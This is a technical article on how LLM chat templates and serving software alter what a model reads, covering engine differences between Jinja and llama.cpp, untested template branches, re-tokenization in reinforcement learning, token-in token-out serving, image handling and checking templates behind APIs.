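The program couldn't check 174 of the 359 chat repositories, so the share that differs from a reference version could be anywhere from 7% to 56%. The total of 359 assumes that all the repositories in the other four rows contain chat models. The sample consists of popular repositories, so the result may not apply to obscure ones.

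The survey used Python's Jinja to render both templates every time, so it doesn't measure differences between engines. A separate test ran seven standard conversations through 100 popular templates, and Python's Jinja and llama.cpp's version produced the same text every time. This is reassuring for ordinary chat, but none of the seven conversations includes a tool call followed by its result, which is where the proposed template for Kimi K3 had failed in llama.cpp.

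The engines did differ on less common input:

| Input | Python's Jinja | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Message content sent as a list of parts | Some templates stop with an error | Joins the parts into one text first |
| A template that uses `//` to divide whole numbers | Runs | Can't load the template |
| A request without certain reasoning settings | Leaves them undefined | Supplies default values |

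They could also disagree when a message had an empty value in place of content. The first row applies to a popular copy of Qwen3-Coder, whose template raises an error in Python but not in llama.cpp. The difference in the last row can change the output without raising an error, because a template may choose its text based on whether a setting exists.

These results are fairly trustworthy because *ggufdoctor* runs llama.cpp's own code. Its output matched the real server's in 99 of 100 tests, and the one mismatch came from a rewrite for Gemma 4 that the server performs before it runs the template. But the server also makes other changes at that stage, such as converting tool arguments between formats. The most reliable comparison therefore uses the prompt produced by the deployed server, in the exact version that will serve the model.

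### Branches that did not run

A template is a program, and a rendering shows only the instructions that ran for one conversation. Suppose a developer adds this harmless condition:

```
{%- if messages|length > 20 %}
    {{- 'Keep the answer short.' }}
{%- endif %}
```

A test with two messages produces the same prompt as before. The reminder appears only when the conversation has more than 20 messages.

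Real conditions can interact in ways that are harder to predict. The vLLM encoder for DeepSeek V4 removes old reasoning when the model is in reasoning mode. By default, the same step deletes any developer message that comes before the latest user message. However, the encoder skips the whole step if the conversation defines a tool. Take a developer message, "Answer briefly.", followed by a user's question:

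| Reasoning | Tools defined | What the encoder does with "Answer briefly." |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Writes it as a user message |
| Off | Yes | Writes it as a user message |
| On | No | Deletes it |
| On | Yes | Writes it as a user message |

Three of the four renderings contain the instruction. DeepSeek intended the developer role in V3.2 only for search agents, and its own service rejects the role, so the omission may not be a fault in the encoder. But a developer who tested only with tools would have no reason to expect the instruction to disappear without them.

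The *ggufdoctor* survey found four repositories that matched the original in every conversation except those with tools. Two were copies of Qwen3-Coder, and one was Qwen's own GGUF version of Qwen2.5-3B. The survey can miss text that depends on the date, because its program sets the date to a fixed value.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a template with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has up to 1,024 possible paths. A developer can instead read the source, list its conditions, and write conversations that make each one true and then false, which takes at most 20 renderings here. These tests can still miss a case that requires several conditions at once, as the deleted message does, so conditions that affect the same text need to be tested together. Sample conversations are also unlikely to expose a template backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, which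 is a reason to compare the source with the original developer's version.

### Why a rebuilt conversation can have different token IDs

As vLLM's "HAVING" example showed, the same text can have more than one set of token IDs. This happens because tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, which stay in the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5, for example, "The" is a single token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too (Dong and Qin, 2026, *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*). The tokenizer always encodes "The" as the single token, but the model generates one token at a time and can produce "T" followed by "he".

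The tokens can also change when a server turns a reply into structured data for the application and renders it again on the next request. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that rendering a whole conversation can give a different result from rendering its parts and joining them, because a template may remove old reasoning.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a case in which a single wrong token led the server to extract the name of a tool that didn't exist. The saved conversation contains a structured call to that tool, but not the tokens that caused the error. Rendering the conversation again gives the developer a good idea of what the model read on the next turn, but not exactly what it wrote on the previous one.

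The difference is usually small for ordinary debugging. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded maths answers from four models. Up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did. These results don't cover tool calls, which go through more conversions.

The difference matters more in reinforcement learning, where the training program raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose. If the program tokenizes saved text again, it may adjust tokens that the model never produced. To measure how sensitive training is to this, Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 in the answers of a small Qwen2.5 model. The resulting change in a single training update was about 56% as large as the change from using a different batch of answers. They altered about 50 times as many tokens as tokenizing the text again did at its worst, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm in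 normal use.

They also trained pairs of models on the same answers, one model on the original tokens and the other on altered tokens, this time with a tenth of them split. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average difference in accuracy across all the pairs could have been due to chance.

### How token-in, token-out serving avoids the change

Token-in, token-out serving keeps the original token IDs throughout. LMSYS (2026) describes it as a principle for training agents, under which the trainer evaluates exactly the tokens that the engine read and produced. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes LMSYS's training software, in which the agent still sends ordinary messages. The server renders the first prompt into IDs, then saves those IDs and the model's output after each reply, so it doesn't have to recover earlier output from the messages.

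Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains how to add a tool result to such a record:

1. Keep the prompt and the model's reply as one list of token IDs.
2. Decode a copy of the reply to find the tool call, and run the tool.
3. Render a short dummy conversation with and without a tool result, and take the tokens that the result added.
4. Append those tokens to the list and let the model continue.

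The text from the second step never goes back into the prompt. The third step requires a prefix-preserving template, and Qwen3's original template isn't one. The other 18 model families that Hugging Face tested all passed.

Some agents summarise or delete old messages when a conversation gets too long. The model then reads a history it didn't generate, and no unbroken record exists. Hugging Face treats everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and trains only on the tokens after it. This keeps the training accurate but can waste most of a long conversation.

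Keeping the original tokens can also hide a faulty template. A model may be trained on one format and then deployed with a template that adds an extra space. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check to prevent this, which inserts the model's raw output into the production template after every step and fails unless the result matches the training record exactly.

A developer who needs to know what a model wrote should save the token IDs when the model generates them, for example with vLLM's `return_token_ids` setting.

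### Images

A template can only output text, so it inserts a placeholder for an image. A separate projection model converts the image into input the language model can use. For GGUF models, the projection model usually comes in a second file, according to NobodyWho. The rendered prompt can therefore be correct even if that file is missing or belongs to another model.

Serving software may also discard an image before it reaches the model. If a tool returns a screenshot, vLLM's encoder for DeepSeek V4 replaces it with a short note saying this type of content is unsupported. The application's messages still contain the screenshot, but the model receives only the note.

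The developer should look for such notes in the rendered prompt, then send a picture of a random number that appears nowhere in the text and ask the model to read it. A correct answer shows that the image reached the model, but a wrong one could mean only that the model misread the number.

### Templates behind an API

With a closed model, customers can't inspect the template or the resulting tokens. OpenAI's public service reports how many tokens a request used and can return probabilities for the output, but it doesn't return token IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning. Microsoft also warns that the same request can produce quite different tokens in different serving software, so an open model's published template may not match what a hosting company runs.

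For an open model, the customer can render the same conversation locally and compare its token count with the one in the service's usage report. If the report includes the template's tokens, a missing generation prompt or an extra system message will change the count. A matching count is weaker evidence, because one role name could replace another without changing the length.

Behavioural tests can catch some of the remaining differences. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) is a guide to testing any provider that serves gpt-oss. For a closed model, a customer can send the same few requests every day and record the token counts and replies. If the input count for an identical request changes, the provider has changed the template, the tokenizer or its method of counting, and the customer knows to repeat any tests that depended on the old behaviour.
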